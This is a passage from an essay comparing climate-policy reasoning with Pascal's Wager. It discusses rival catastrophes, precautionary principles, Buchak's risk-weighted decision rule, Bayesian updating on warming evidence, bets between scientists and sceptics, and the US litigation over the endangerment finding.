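If *a* and *b* are equal, the two disasters cancel out, but the ordinary harm from warming, which the formula leaves out, still counts in favour of cuts. On van der Ploeg and Rezai's figures, that harm alone justifies a carbon price for anyone who thinks the sceptics are less than about 71% likely to be right. Waiting is therefore justified only if *b* exceeds *a* by enough to outweigh the ordinary gain from the cuts.

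The comparison is much more delicate for someone who thinks that no ordinary gain can ever outweigh a chance of extinction. Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, give the precautionary principle a mathematical form that allows for such priorities. Their proposal keeps all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, according to *A trilemma for the lexical utility model*. Continuity says roughly that a gain can make up for the chance of a terrible outcome if that chance is small enough. Without it, avoiding catastrophe can take absolute priority over money. *C* would then no longer matter in our formula, and the choice would depend entirely on whether *a* was larger than *b*, even if they differed by only one in a billion. As with Duncan's two gods, we would have to compare the disasters more precisely than anyone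 can.

### Comparing the mechanisms

The obvious reply to the sceptic is that *a* is much larger than *b*. Rendall accepts that almost anything we do could in principle end in catastrophe, but says we usually have no more reason to fear acting than not acting. He thinks climate change is different because we understand how greenhouse gases cause warming, and have theoretical and empirical grounds for thinking higher concentrations are more dangerous. In Manson's example, by contrast, the cuts have to cause a worldwide depression, the depression has to bring militarists to power, and the militarists have to start a nuclear war.

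A chain like this soon becomes improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that the cuts have a 5% chance of causing a worldwide depression, that such a depression has a 10% chance of producing militarist regimes, and that those regimes have a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. Militarist governments did gain power during the Depression of the 1930s, so the later steps are conceivable. The first step is the weakest, because a government that saw its climate policy causing a depression could relax the policy.

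Unchecked warming could start the same chain. Severe damage to harvests and cities might also cause a depression, with the same risk of militarism and war, so the sceptic can't count those later steps against the cuts alone. This objection to the cuts depends on whether they make a depression more likely overall, after allowing for the depressions they might prevent.

This reply is strong when the harm is serious but would not end civilisation. It is weaker for extinction, because showing that more warming is more dangerous doesn't show how likely it is to cause extinction. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, says that researchers disagree about whether climate change threatens a global catastrophe. Some call it a grave threat to civilisation and others expect relatively mild effects. Someone who gives the worst climate outcomes a very low probability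 can't dismiss the rival disaster just because it is improbable.

Rendall adapts a case from Elster in which television broadcasts might attract visitors from space, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other danger. The two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. If we suspect, very tentatively, that destruction is slightly more likely, should we stop broadcasting *The Simpsons*? Rendall finds the question less silly than it sounds. He thinks the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even if it was only about three in a million. But physicists could calculate that risk and correct their estimate by studying the mechanism, whereas a hunch about aliens might reverse tomorrow.

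Some dangers of mitigation also have a well-understood mechanism. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that manufacturers use natural gas to make ammonia for fertiliser, which helps to feed billions of people. A shortage of fertiliser leads to hunger. Making materials such as ammonia, steel, cement and plastics produces 31% of annual greenhouse gas emissions, compared with 27% for electricity. A country that gave up fossil fuels before it had substitutes could damage its food supply, its economy and its chances of escaping poverty.

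Eugen Pissarskoi makes a proposal that comes close to Elster's example. He argues that holding greenhouse gases at 560 parts per million might lead to anything from 1°C to 11°C of warming, so the only safe course is to return to the pre-industrial level of 280. But removing that much carbon dioxide from the air would take enormous amounts of land and water, which people need for growing food. Pissarskoi accepts that the resulting conflicts could end in nuclear war. He still prefers the removal plan because he thinks people can intervene in a social crisis but can't stop a natural process beyond a certain point.

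Steigleder and colleagues find this way of choosing too sweeping. Governments might cope better with rapid warming, perhaps by reflecting some sunlight back into space, than with widespread social conflict. They also object that the 11°C figure comes from a single model with an unusually high climate sensitivity, and that Pissarskoi assumes complete ignorance about the danger, which rules out asking how likely it is. His argument has the same weakness as the catastrophe principle, since it supports extreme measures to avoid one disaster but provides only a rough rule for dealing with the other.

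For a sceptic, hunger is a much better rival catastrophe than nuclear war, but it is a risk of cutting emissions in a particular way. A government can begin with power stations, leave fertiliser until there is a substitute, and protect poor households from higher energy prices. Steigleder and colleagues say it would be a complete misunderstanding to read them as denying the importance of limiting warming. But they argue that some delay may be necessary to avoid other disasters, and they doubt that limiting warming to 2°C is realistic. Their argument is a strong one against cutting emissions quickly regardless of the consequences, but it does not support abandoning the cuts.

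### Ruling out invented dangers

Franklin would rule out many of these comparisons from the start. He observes that the safety committee of a nuclear power station deals with the risks it knows about and has some reason to fear. It doesn't employ philosophers to explain a "many catastrophes objection", according to which no precaution is worth taking. Criminal courts work in a similar way. The English judge Lord Denning said the law would fail to protect the community if it let "fanciful possibilities" deflect the course of justice.

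Franklin holds that a possibility somebody has merely thought up should have a probability of zero, so a god invented to embarrass Pascal does not belong in the table. It could be included if someone found a "half-way reasonable argument" for it. Having more than two serious options does not defeat the Wager either. A power station with many real hazards can still calculate where to spend its money, though it has to do so more carefully.

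Franklin is right about how people make practical decisions, and his point answers a sceptic who offers only a story. He goes further than he needs to by setting the probability at exactly zero, since a story can be absurdly improbable without being certainly false. A negligible probability is enough to dismiss the story unless the stakes are infinite, in which case the probability must be zero. That may be why critics of the Wager find his answer too convenient.

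His test allows some rival catastrophes. Elster specifies that his model of economic collapse is plausible, so it would belong in the table if anyone produced it. The fertiliser problem already belongs there. Environmentalists have to pass the same test, and a campaigner who relies on the bare possibility that warming will kill everyone is in no better position than the sceptic.

Someone also has to decide which possibilities are serious, and people with a case to make may leave out inconvenient ones. Franklin thinks Pascal did this when he offered his readers a choice between Catholicism and atheism. Well-informed Parisians knew that Catholics disagreed about whether a person who wagered against God could be saved. Some Jesuits held that good works might save such a person, which would give the unbeliever a chance at the infinite prize too. A climate table with only two rows can mislead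 in the same way.

### How much evidence is enough

Many defenders of the precautionary principle try to solve the problem by requiring a minimum standard of evidence. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts his 2006 version to threats that are in some sense realistic. Henry Shue, who also writes on climate ethics, requires a serious possibility. Neither asks for an exact probability. The evidence can include knowledge of how a disaster would happen or independent lines of research that point to it.

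Defenders of a minimum standard of evidence often add that worse harms require less evidence, but only once a threat has met that minimum. Without the minimum, anyone could make up for a lack of evidence by imagining a bigger disaster, as Pascal's mugger does.

The standard of evidence excludes Manson's scenario if nobody can give good grounds for its first step, and it admits serious harm from warming. But Turner and Hartzell argue that no level of evidence works well as the threshold. If the slightest sign of danger is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat, and we return to the catastrophe principle. If we require strong evidence, the precautionary principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it.

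They show how this affects the best-known versions of the precautionary principle. The Wingspread statement, which environmentalists and scientists agreed on at a 1998 conference, calls for precautions against threats of harm even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It doesn't specify how much evidence makes something a threat. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 says that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A polluter could comply with this wording and still do nothing, as long as they gave a reason other than scientific uncertainty.

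A weak standard also makes it harder to choose a remedy. The less we know about what causes a harm, the less we know about what would prevent it. Even when we do know, the principle sets no upper limit on precaution, because we could nearly always do more. Adding the word "cost-effective" sets a limit, but only by bringing back the comparison of costs and benefits that many supporters of the principle hoped to avoid.

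The dilemma is real, but it is easier to escape than Turner and Hartzell suggest. A principle can require good evidence that a danger exists without requiring certainty about its size. The boundary between realistic and unrealistic threats will be vague, but there can still be clear cases on either side. Climate change is clearly a realistic threat, because we know that emissions warm the planet even though we are unsure how much damage will follow. A runaway release of methane from the seabed is nearer the boundary, and people who agree on the evidence may disagree about whether it counts as realistic.

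We can treat a doubtful model of disaster like one of the two fire advisers and weight its estimate by our credence in it. This applies to a model of economic collapse as much as to a model of the climate.

*What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe* narrows the principle in another way, by restricting it to dangers that can spread through a whole system rather than stay local. Someone crossing a road risks, at worst, being killed by a car, so the precautionary principle doesn't require them to stay at home. This restriction keeps the principle from forbidding everyday life, but it doesn't exclude a worldwide depression or a nuclear war, which would certainly spread.

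We can therefore use a minimum standard to shorten the list of dangers, but not to choose between two that both meet it. Gardiner and Shue avoid this difficulty by borrowing an argument for maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls recommended the rule for a special kind of choice, in which we don't know the probabilities, one option is sure to be tolerable, and the other might be intolerable. Steigleder and colleagues reply that climate policy doesn't fit this description, because ambitious mitigation is not a single well-defined option and some versions of it might be intolerable for people in poor countries. If they are right, we have to weigh the dangers on both sides, and we can't do that with maximin.

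### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The German philosopher Hans Jonas held that we should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Turner and Hartzell complain that he doesn't say how much more. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes a rule that can specify how much, giving extra weight to worse outcomes without ignoring better ones.

She illustrates it with two policies and their effects on future people. The numbers are invented:

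| | Severe climate change | Little noticeable warming |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow emissions** | −10,000, with probability 5% | 500, with probability 95% |
| **Limit emissions** | −10,000, with probability 1% | 0, with probability 99% |

One way to calculate expected utility is to start with the value of the worst outcome and add the improvement offered by the better one, multiplied by its probability. Allowing emissions then comes to −10,000 + (0.95 × 10,500) = −25, and limiting them to −10,000 + (0.99 × 10,000) = −100, so allowing emissions has the higher expected utility. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because the worst outcome is the same under both.

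Buchak lets people multiply the improvement by something smaller than its probability, with the size of the reduction depending on their attitude to risk. One attitude she considers reasonable replaces each probability *p* with *p*^2.5, so 0.95 becomes about 0.880 and 0.99 becomes about 0.975. The value of allowing emissions is then about −764 and the value of limiting them is about −248, so limiting them is much better. Someone with this attitude gives the worse half of the possibilities nearly five times as much weight as the better half. Buchak thinks this is close to the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have, though she calls her numbers very speculative.

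What people give up by being cautious still matters under this rule. In the example, they lose 500 by limiting emissions if severe climate change doesn't happen. Under expected utility, limiting emissions would be better only if that loss were below about 421. With Buchak's weighting, it is better up to a loss of about 1,086. A cautious person will therefore accept a loss about two and a half times as large, whereas a precautionary principle that doesn't mention such losses would have them accept a loss of any size.

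We can also use her numbers to test a rival catastrophe. Suppose limiting emissions carries an extra risk of an economic collapse as bad as severe climate change. An extra risk of 0.1% lowers the policy's value only from −248 to about −273. The cuts remain the better choice until the extra risk reaches about 2.1%, more than half of the four percentage points by which they reduce the climate risk. Manson's chain of events would have to be far more probable than it looks to change the decision.

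Buchak defends such caution by arguing that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. A driver should ask her passengers before taking them in a car with broken seat belts, but she needn't ask before mending the belts, even if that makes her late. Since future people would suffer most from severe climate change and we can't ask them, we should choose cautiously on their behalf.

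A critic may reply that future people could also blame us for being too cautious, if our emissions cuts left them poorer for no reason. Buchak admits that she can't explain why taking too much risk should be worse than taking too little, but she thinks the difference matches how we treat people who make decisions for others. The seat belt example supports her, but arriving late does passengers very little harm, so the example is less persuasive if caution means prolonging poverty.

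Buchak's rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes whatever causes them, so it does not inherently favour preventing climate change. If emission cuts were more likely than emissions to end in collapse, the rule would count more strongly against the cuts than expected utility does. The rule also needs probabilities for both dangers, and Buchak leaves open exactly what to do when these are imprecise or experts disagree. She suggests that precaution may still be right if many of the models give a bad outcome more than some small probability. To use that suggestion against emission cuts, a sceptic would have to produce models in which the cuts lead to collapse, but Elster only asked his readers to suppose that there was one.

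## Evidence can settle a scientific claim

Elster asked readers to imagine a model in which giving up fossil fuels leads to extinction. Nobody can test an imaginary model, but scientists can test most claims about the climate because those claims predict what instruments will record. If a brighter Sun were causing the recent warming, for example, the upper atmosphere should have warmed along with the lower.

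Critics of the climate analogy stress this difference most, because Pascal starts from a question on which "reason can decide nothing". Even Bergkamp, who compares belief in climate catastrophe to religious faith, concedes that we can learn more about the climate through research.

### How evidence changes a credence

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells a person how far to change a credence when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

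*odds afterwards* = *odds beforehand* × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a doubter thinks God is as likely to exist as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. If everything the doubter observes is equally likely either way, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds never change. Now suppose the doubter gives the same odds to a claim about the climate, and three independent results arrive, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to 1, which is a credence of 99.9%. A doubter who began at 1 to 99 would end at 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any climate study.

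The results have to be independent for this to work. Suppose each result is practically certain if the claim is true and has a 10% chance if it is false, but there is a 1% chance that all three come from a faulty instrument that would produce them even if the claim is false. The chance of getting all three when the claim is false is then about 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and the odds rise only to about 91 to 1. A result from a different instrument would then help much more than further results from the same one, which would add little.

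Under Bayes's rule, evidence can bring a person's credence in a claim arbitrarily close to zero, but can reduce it to zero only if that evidence would have been impossible had the claim been true. Ordinary evidence therefore can't get a doubter out of Pascal's wager, which applies at any probability above zero. In climate policy, ordinary evidence can move a person's credence across the threshold that determines whether they should act.

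### Whether the world is warming, and why

The claim that the world is not warming is the easiest to check. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that the average temperature in 2016–2025 was 1.26°C above that of 1850–1900, with an uncertainty range of 1.13–1.36°C. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) compares several statistical methods and finds that the choice of method barely affects estimates of the current level of warming but affects estimates of its rate and acceleration much more. How quickly warming is speeding up is still open to argument, but there is hardly any room to deny that the world has warmed.

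The latest full assessment of the causes of warming is the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The report called the human influence on warming "unequivocal". The world had warmed by 1.06°C by 2010–2019, and the report's best estimate of the human contribution was 1.07°C. The Sun and volcanoes had contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C. The next assessment is about two years away, and the IPCC (2026) was still asking experts to review a first draft of its physical science volume this autumn.

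Using the methods of the 2021 report, Forster and colleagues attribute 1.24°C of the latest decade's 1.26°C to human activity. Their range for the human contribution is 1.0–1.5°C, so even the low end would account for about four-fifths of the warming.

Fingerprint studies test attribution more directly, because different causes of warming leave different patterns in the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, while a brighter Sun would warm both. Researchers use climate models to work out the pattern that human emissions should produce, measure how strongly it has grown in satellite records, and compare that growth with what natural variability alone produces.

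In 2019 Benjamin Santer and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* that the human fingerprint had passed the five-sigma level in all three of the main satellite records. Two well-known climate sceptics, John Christy and Roy Spencer, maintain one of those records. Particle physicists require five sigma before announcing a discovery, and natural variability alone would produce a match this strong about once in 3.5 million tries. In 2023 Santer's group added measurements from higher in the stratosphere, which made the fingerprint about five times easier to detect.

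One in 3.5 million is the probability of such a strong match if nature alone were responsible and the researchers had estimated natural variability correctly, not the probability that the sceptics are right. The researchers may have made a mistake, and as with the faulty instrument, that possibility limits how far the odds can move. But thermometers, satellites and ocean measurements would all have to be misleading in the same direction. Any exact probability that emissions are harmless would be guesswork, but the 10% that van der Ploeg and Rezai considered is much higher than this evidence supports.

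### Bets on the temperature

Some scientists and sceptics have put money on their predictions. In 2005 James Annan, a British climate scientist then working in Japan, offered to bet against people who rejected the mainstream projections. *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (Waldman, 2018) reports that seven prominent sceptics refused, but two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, eventually accepted. The table includes their bet and several others.

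| Bettors | Terms | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Hansen and Hugh Ellsaesser, 1989 | $100 on a new temperature record within three years | Hansen won in 1990 | Paid in 1991 |
| Annan against Mashnich and Bashkirtsev, 2005 | $10,000 on 2012–2017 being warmer than 1998–2003 | Annan won | Not paid |
| Chris Hope against Ian Plimer and Alan Rudge, 2011 | £1,000 each on 2015 being warmer than 2008 | Hope won | Rudge accepted that he had to pay |
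| Dana Nuccitelli and Rob Honeycutt against the blogger Pierre Gosselin and his readers | Money for charity on 2011–2020 being warmer than 2001–2010 | Nuccitelli and Honeycutt won | Some paid, many did not |
| Yoram Bauman against Bryan Caplan, 2014 | $1,000 against $333.33 on 2015–2029 being more than 0.05°C warmer than 2000–2014 | Bauman is far ahead | Not due until the period ends |

Annan's bet gave the Russians an advantage, because 1998 was an unusually hot year. DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) reports that both sides agreed in advance to use temperature data from a US government centre, so there was no argument about the measurements. After losing, Bashkirtsev proposed another bet for $100,000, but Annan declined because he didn't expect to be paid.

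The odds people ask for can be as informative as the result. The physicist Richard Lindzen had forecast that the climate was as likely to cool as to warm over the next twenty years. RealClimate reported in 2005 that when Annan offered him a bet, Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1 in his favour. He would have won $10,000 if temperatures fell and lost $200 if they rose, a good bet for anyone who thought the chance of cooling was above 200/10,200, or about 2%. Lindzen may have wanted a bargain, but someone who thought cooling had a 50% chance could have expected to profit at much less generous odds.

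Caplan, an economist, was more forthcoming. He argued on Econlib that he should get the better odds because the experts were claiming knowledge while he was claiming ignorance. He asked for 2 to 1, and Bauman gave him 3 to 1. At those odds, Caplan expects to gain if the chance that warming will pause is above 25%. Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), on Bauman's site, shows that 2015–2025 averaged 1.01°C above the twentieth-century mean, against the bet's threshold of 0.68°C. To win, Caplan needs the remaining four years to average about 1.25°C colder than the first eleven.

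Hope, an economist at Cambridge, found a way to profit from the disagreement. Plimer and Rudge gave him even odds that 2015 would be warmer than 2008. Skeptical Science's *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* recounts that Annan then offered him 4 to 1 on the opposite result. By putting £500 on a cooler 2015, Hope could have gained £1,500 if the year was warmer and broken even if it was cooler.

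These results count heavily against people who predicted cooling, but they are much weaker evidence about why the world warmed. Suppose the mainstream view gave Annan a 95% chance of winning, and a rival theory on which cooling and warming were equally likely gave him 50%. His win would then move even odds between the two theories only to 1.9 to 1 in favour of the mainstream view. A sceptic who expected natural warming to continue might also have given him 95%, and then his win would not move the odds at all. A reader on Econlib (2014) made a related objection to Bauman's terms, that the bet should depend on emissions. If the world had suddenly stopped burning coal, slower warming would not have refuted anyone's physics. A temperature bet also doesn't test whether the warming does much harm or whether preventing it is worth the cost.

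RealClimate's *Don't climate bet against the house* (2021) adds that bets are supposed to separate sincere beliefs from rhetoric, which they can't do if the losers never intended to pay. Having a third party hold the money beforehand would solve this.

Bets can also expose exaggeration on the mainstream side. Annan lost a bet that 2010 would set a temperature record. Connolley, the critic of Craven's grid, won several bets that Arctic sea ice would not collapse as fast as some people predicted.

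### Climate sensitivity

People who agree that emissions cause warming can still disagree about how much. A US report in 1979 put climate sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range for most of its history. The range narrowed after Steven Sherwood and 24 co-authors combined the physics of clouds and other feedbacks with the recorded warming and evidence from ancient climates. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Scientific Evidence on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) gives the IPCC's current best estimate as 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves up to a 34% chance that the true value is outside the range.

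Some sceptics dispute the narrower range. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), published on Judith Curry's website Climate Etc., challenges the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues and notes how much it influenced the IPCC. In 2022, the independent researcher Nic Lewis reworked their calculation with different statistical methods and some different data. His best estimate was about 2.2°C, with a likely range of roughly 1.75–2.7°C. Other researchers have produced higher estimates than the IPCC's. In *Climate Sensitivity*, a commentator writing as justdean compares one recent range of 2.1–4.1°C with another of 3–5°C and concludes that most of the serious disagreement is between about 3°C and 4°C.

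This dispute matters more to policy than the one about attribution. If harm rises with the square of warming, as it does in the 2023 edition of DICE, a sensitivity of 2.2°C instead of 3°C reduces the harm by almost half, because (2.2/3)² is about 0.54. A 10% credence that emissions are harmless reduces the expected harm by only a tenth. Defending Lewis would therefore help a sceptic argue for a lower carbon price much more than questioning whether humans are responsible. But a sensitivity of 4°C instead of 3°C raises the harm by more than three-quarters.

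Only a very low sensitivity would make the warming negligible, and the IPCC gives less than a 1% chance to anything below 1.5°C.

### How a doubter should respond to new assessments

Freeman, Groom and colleagues show in *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (June 2026) that stronger evidence of warming need not make a doubter more willing to act. They consider a policymaker who expects less warming than the IPCC does, reads one of its reports and updates by Bayes's rule. The full calculation is in an earlier version, *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report* (2025).

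The policymaker's willingness to act is the amount they would pay to prevent all future climate damage. In the model, it rises with the average of *T*², where *T* is climate sensitivity. This average equals the variance of *T*, which measures how uncertain the policymaker is, plus the square of the expected sensitivity. A policymaker can therefore be willing to pay more because they expect more warming or because they are less sure how much to expect.

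The table compares the IPCC reports of 2013 and 2021 with the beliefs of a policymaker who starts out expecting 2°C. The last column follows from the means and spreads that Freeman and colleagues give.

| Beliefs about climate sensitivity | Expected value | Chance above 6°C | Average of *T*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2013 report at face value | 3.2°C | 8.4% | 14.2 |
| The 2021 report at face value | 3.3°C | 0.4% | 11.5 |
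| The doubter before reading either | 2.0°C | 4.1% | 8.0 |
| The doubter after reading only the 2013 report | 2.5°C | 1.7% | 7.6 |
| The doubter after reading only the 2021 report | 3.1°C | 0.1% | 10.1 |

Someone who simply adopts the IPCC's figures should be willing to pay less after the 2021 report than after the 2013 one, because the worst outcomes have become much less likely, even though the expected warming is slightly higher.

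The doubter responds differently. After reading the 2013 report, they expect more warming but are slightly less willing to pay, because the report also persuades them that extreme warming is unlikely. The 2021 report raises the amount of warming they expect by enough to outweigh the effect of their reduced uncertainty, so they become more willing to act.

A report makes this doubter more willing to act only if its middle estimate, the value that sensitivity is equally likely to be above or below, exceeds about 2.8°C. On the curves that Freeman and colleagues fit, the middle estimate is 2.7°C for the 2013 report and 3.2°C for the 2021 report. The scientists' confidence does not change the 2.8°C threshold. More confidence moves the doubter closer to the scientists' estimate but also removes more uncertainty, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

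Freeman and colleagues suggest that this could explain the results of a 2016 experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov. People who read about the scientific consensus became more likely to believe in human-caused climate change, but no more willing to give money to combat it. Deryugina and Shurchkov list other possible explanations, including partisanship and selective attention.

The model also assumes that the doubter accepts the IPCC's stated uncertainty and that the doubter's errors are independent of the IPCC's. Many sceptics think the IPCC exaggerates, so its findings would change their views less. Even so, evidence can increase or reduce doubt in the model, which shows that a person can be persuaded by the science and still rationally decline to pay more.

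### Harm and cost

The last two sceptic claims are the hardest to settle. There is good evidence that warming is already causing harm. Forster and colleagues find, for example, that the number of marine heatwave days more than tripled between 1991 and 2025. But a policymaker also has to know how much the total harm will cost, and those estimates are much less stable than estimates of temperature. DICE's estimate of the damage at a given temperature rose considerably between its 2016 and 2023 editions. The increase weakened the sceptics' case, but a later edition could lower the estimate.

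Some technologies have turned out to cost less than many people expected. The IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation found that the unit cost of solar energy and lithium-ion batteries fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019, and that of wind energy by 55%. It also estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would leave world output in 2050 about 1.3–2.7% lower than without further action, before counting the benefits of a cooler climate. Modellers usually assume in such estimates that governments will choose sensible policies, which a sceptic may well doubt.

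Evidence cannot settle all of this dispute. The best carbon price depends heavily on the discount rate, and choosing that rate requires a moral judgment about how much a person born in 2100 should count.

A single figure for the chance that "the sceptics are right" hides these differences. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone gives a probability of one in a thousand to the claim that emissions do not warm the planet, 10% to a climate sensitivity below 2.5°C, and 30% to the claim that a particular climate policy will cost more than it saves. This person could say that the sceptics have a 0.1%, 10% or 30% chance of being right. It would be a mistake to use the 30% in van der Ploeg and Rezai's table, where the sceptics are right if burning coal does not affect the temperature. It would also be a mistake to cite the fingerprint studies in reply to someone who thinks a policy is too expensive.

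### The dispute in the United States

The US government tried to use the sceptics' arguments to undo its climate rules. The legal basis for many of those rules was the 2009 endangerment finding, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. In July 2025 the agency proposed to withdraw the finding, and the Department of Energy published a supporting report by five sceptical researchers: Christy and Spencer (who maintain the satellite record), Curry, Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick.

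The five did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that models had exaggerated the warming, that it would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that very aggressive mitigation could do more harm than good. These are claims of low sensitivity, mild harm and excessive cost. They said little about attribution, except that scientists had underestimated natural influences.

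The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published their own assessment that September. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. They called the evidence of harm to health and welfare "beyond scientific dispute". The assessment contradicts the claim that emissions are harmless, but it doesn't show how much any particular policy is worth.

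Environmental groups also sued over how the Department of Energy had produced its report, accusing it of relying on handpicked sceptics (Clark, 2025, *Judge pauses legal battle over DOE climate report*). A federal court found that the group of five sceptics had violated transparency laws, according to a court filing quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026). Menton thinks the five are among the best people in the field. A breach of transparency law is weak evidence of whether their arguments are correct, though an open review might have caught mistakes.

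The EPA still rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026 and repealed the greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, effective 20 April (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). But the challengers say in the same filing that the final rule no longer claimed to rely on the five researchers' report. The agency now argued, among other justifications, that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile".

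That argument doesn't depend on sceptical science. In Oreskes's formula, the threshold for acting is the cost of mitigation divided by the damage it prevents. If rules for American vehicles would prevent almost no damage, they could fail that test even for someone certain of the mainstream view. The dispute had moved from whether the danger is real to whether these rules would reduce it.

The challengers also reject the futility argument. In a petition described in Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), 16 health and environmental groups call the argument unsupported. They also complain that the public never saw the modelling behind it, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. The courts have moved slowly. In August the sceptical website Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding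 Litigation* (2026) that there was still no schedule for arguing the merits six months after the case began. Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November.

The judges' ruling on the agency's powers and procedures will not be evidence about the climate. *Credible climate planning* describes the American argument over climate change as "akin to a religious war". Evidence can settle a claim without ending the political fight about it, particularly when people distrust whoever collected the evidence. Collecting evidence also takes money, and Forster and colleagues warn that political and funding decisions now threaten some of the ocean and satellite measurements they depend on.

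### Claims that are harder to test

Sceptics have a good reply. Many arguments for drastic climate action rely on the chance of extreme warming, and the evidence for extreme warming is much weaker than the evidence for attribution.

Weitzman's two curves for climate sensitivity are similar in the middle of the range but give different chances of 10°C. Most of what we observe is about equally likely on either curve, so by Bayes's rule it barely changes the odds between them. This leaves us close to the position of Pascal's doubter. It also makes the dismal theorem, which depends on the far end of the curve, hard to confirm or refute.

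The IPCC is more certain about the lower limit of climate sensitivity than the upper limit. It gives less than a 1% chance to a sensitivity below 1.5°C, but it has only medium confidence that 5°C is the upper end of the very likely range.

Caplan and Daniel Reeves, who writes about betting and prediction, argued about a climate risk when nobody could wait for the result. Reeves bet $500 against Caplan's $250 that *Climate Shock*, a book by Wagner and Weitzman, would change Caplan's mind about an important question of climate policy. It didn't, and Reeves paid. On Econlib, Caplan objected to the weight Wagner and Weitzman put on a 10% chance of 6°C of warming. Reeves replied in *Climate Shock Bet* that Caplan had dismissed the figure because he thought they were biased, and had decided they were biased because their book was alarming. If Reeves described Caplan's reasoning accurately, it was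 circular, but readers who trust the figure just because they trust Wagner and Weitzman haven't tested it either.

We can partly test the 10% figure by separating future emissions from the climate's response to them. If carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level, 6°C of warming would require a climate sensitivity of 6°C, which has about a 0.4% chance on the curve that Freeman and colleagues fit to the 2021 report. If it rose to two and a half times that level, a sensitivity of about 4.5°C would be enough, which has about a 7% chance. So 10% was not an absurd estimate for a world with very high emissions, but it is much too high for one in which emissions soon begin to fall.

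Even these percentages depend on the shape of the curve where evidence is scarcest. Studies of clouds and ancient climates can narrow the possibilities, as they did between 2013 and 2021, but they can't show how a modern economy would cope with 6°C of warming, which could be tested directly only by letting it happen. The analogy with Pascal therefore fits claims about extreme warming better than attribution, but sceptics who call these claims untestable also have no test showing that the danger is negligible.

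## Believing a claim and acting on it

Governments have to decide how much to spend on avoiding extreme warming before anyone can test how bad it would be, and they can do so without first settling what to believe. An epistemic reason, such as a measurement or a reliable witness, is a reason to think a claim is true, while a practical reason is a reason to do something. The harm that might follow from ignoring a warning gives us a practical reason to heed it.

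Practical reasons can even favour acquiring a belief. Suppose a billionaire offers you a million dollars to believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. You would have an excellent reason to acquire the belief, perhaps with a hypnotist's help, but no reason to think that the number is even. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, points out that the Wager presupposes this distinction. It can be rational to bring yourself to believe something even when the evidence for it is poor. Rendall gives the more drastic example of a drug that makes people believe in God by impairing their reasoning. He says that taking the drug could be quite rational even if the evidence favoured atheism.

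### Pascal's advice to the unbeliever

Pascal's imaginary opponent eventually accepts the calculation but complains that he is "so made" that he "cannot believe". In *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, Pascal responds with advice rather than more proofs. He tells the man to subdue his passions and to copy people who once had the same trouble, by taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal says this will "naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness". The French is stronger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates its last phrase literally as "will make you a beast".

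The advice relies on a theory of how people form beliefs. Pascal says that we are "as much automatic as intellectual". He thinks proofs convince the mind, but habit does more to sustain belief. He remarks that nobody has proved there will be a tomorrow, yet people believe nothing more firmly. In another fragment, doubters say they would soon give up pleasure if they had faith. Pascal replies that they would soon have faith if they gave up pleasure, and invites them to try it. Trying it would show whether a devout life produces belief, but not whether the belief is true.

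Pascal advises the doubter to act like a believer in order to become one, but he doesn't think the behaviour is enough by itself. He calls it superstition to expect help from outward observances alone, and he describes faith as a gift that God puts into the heart.

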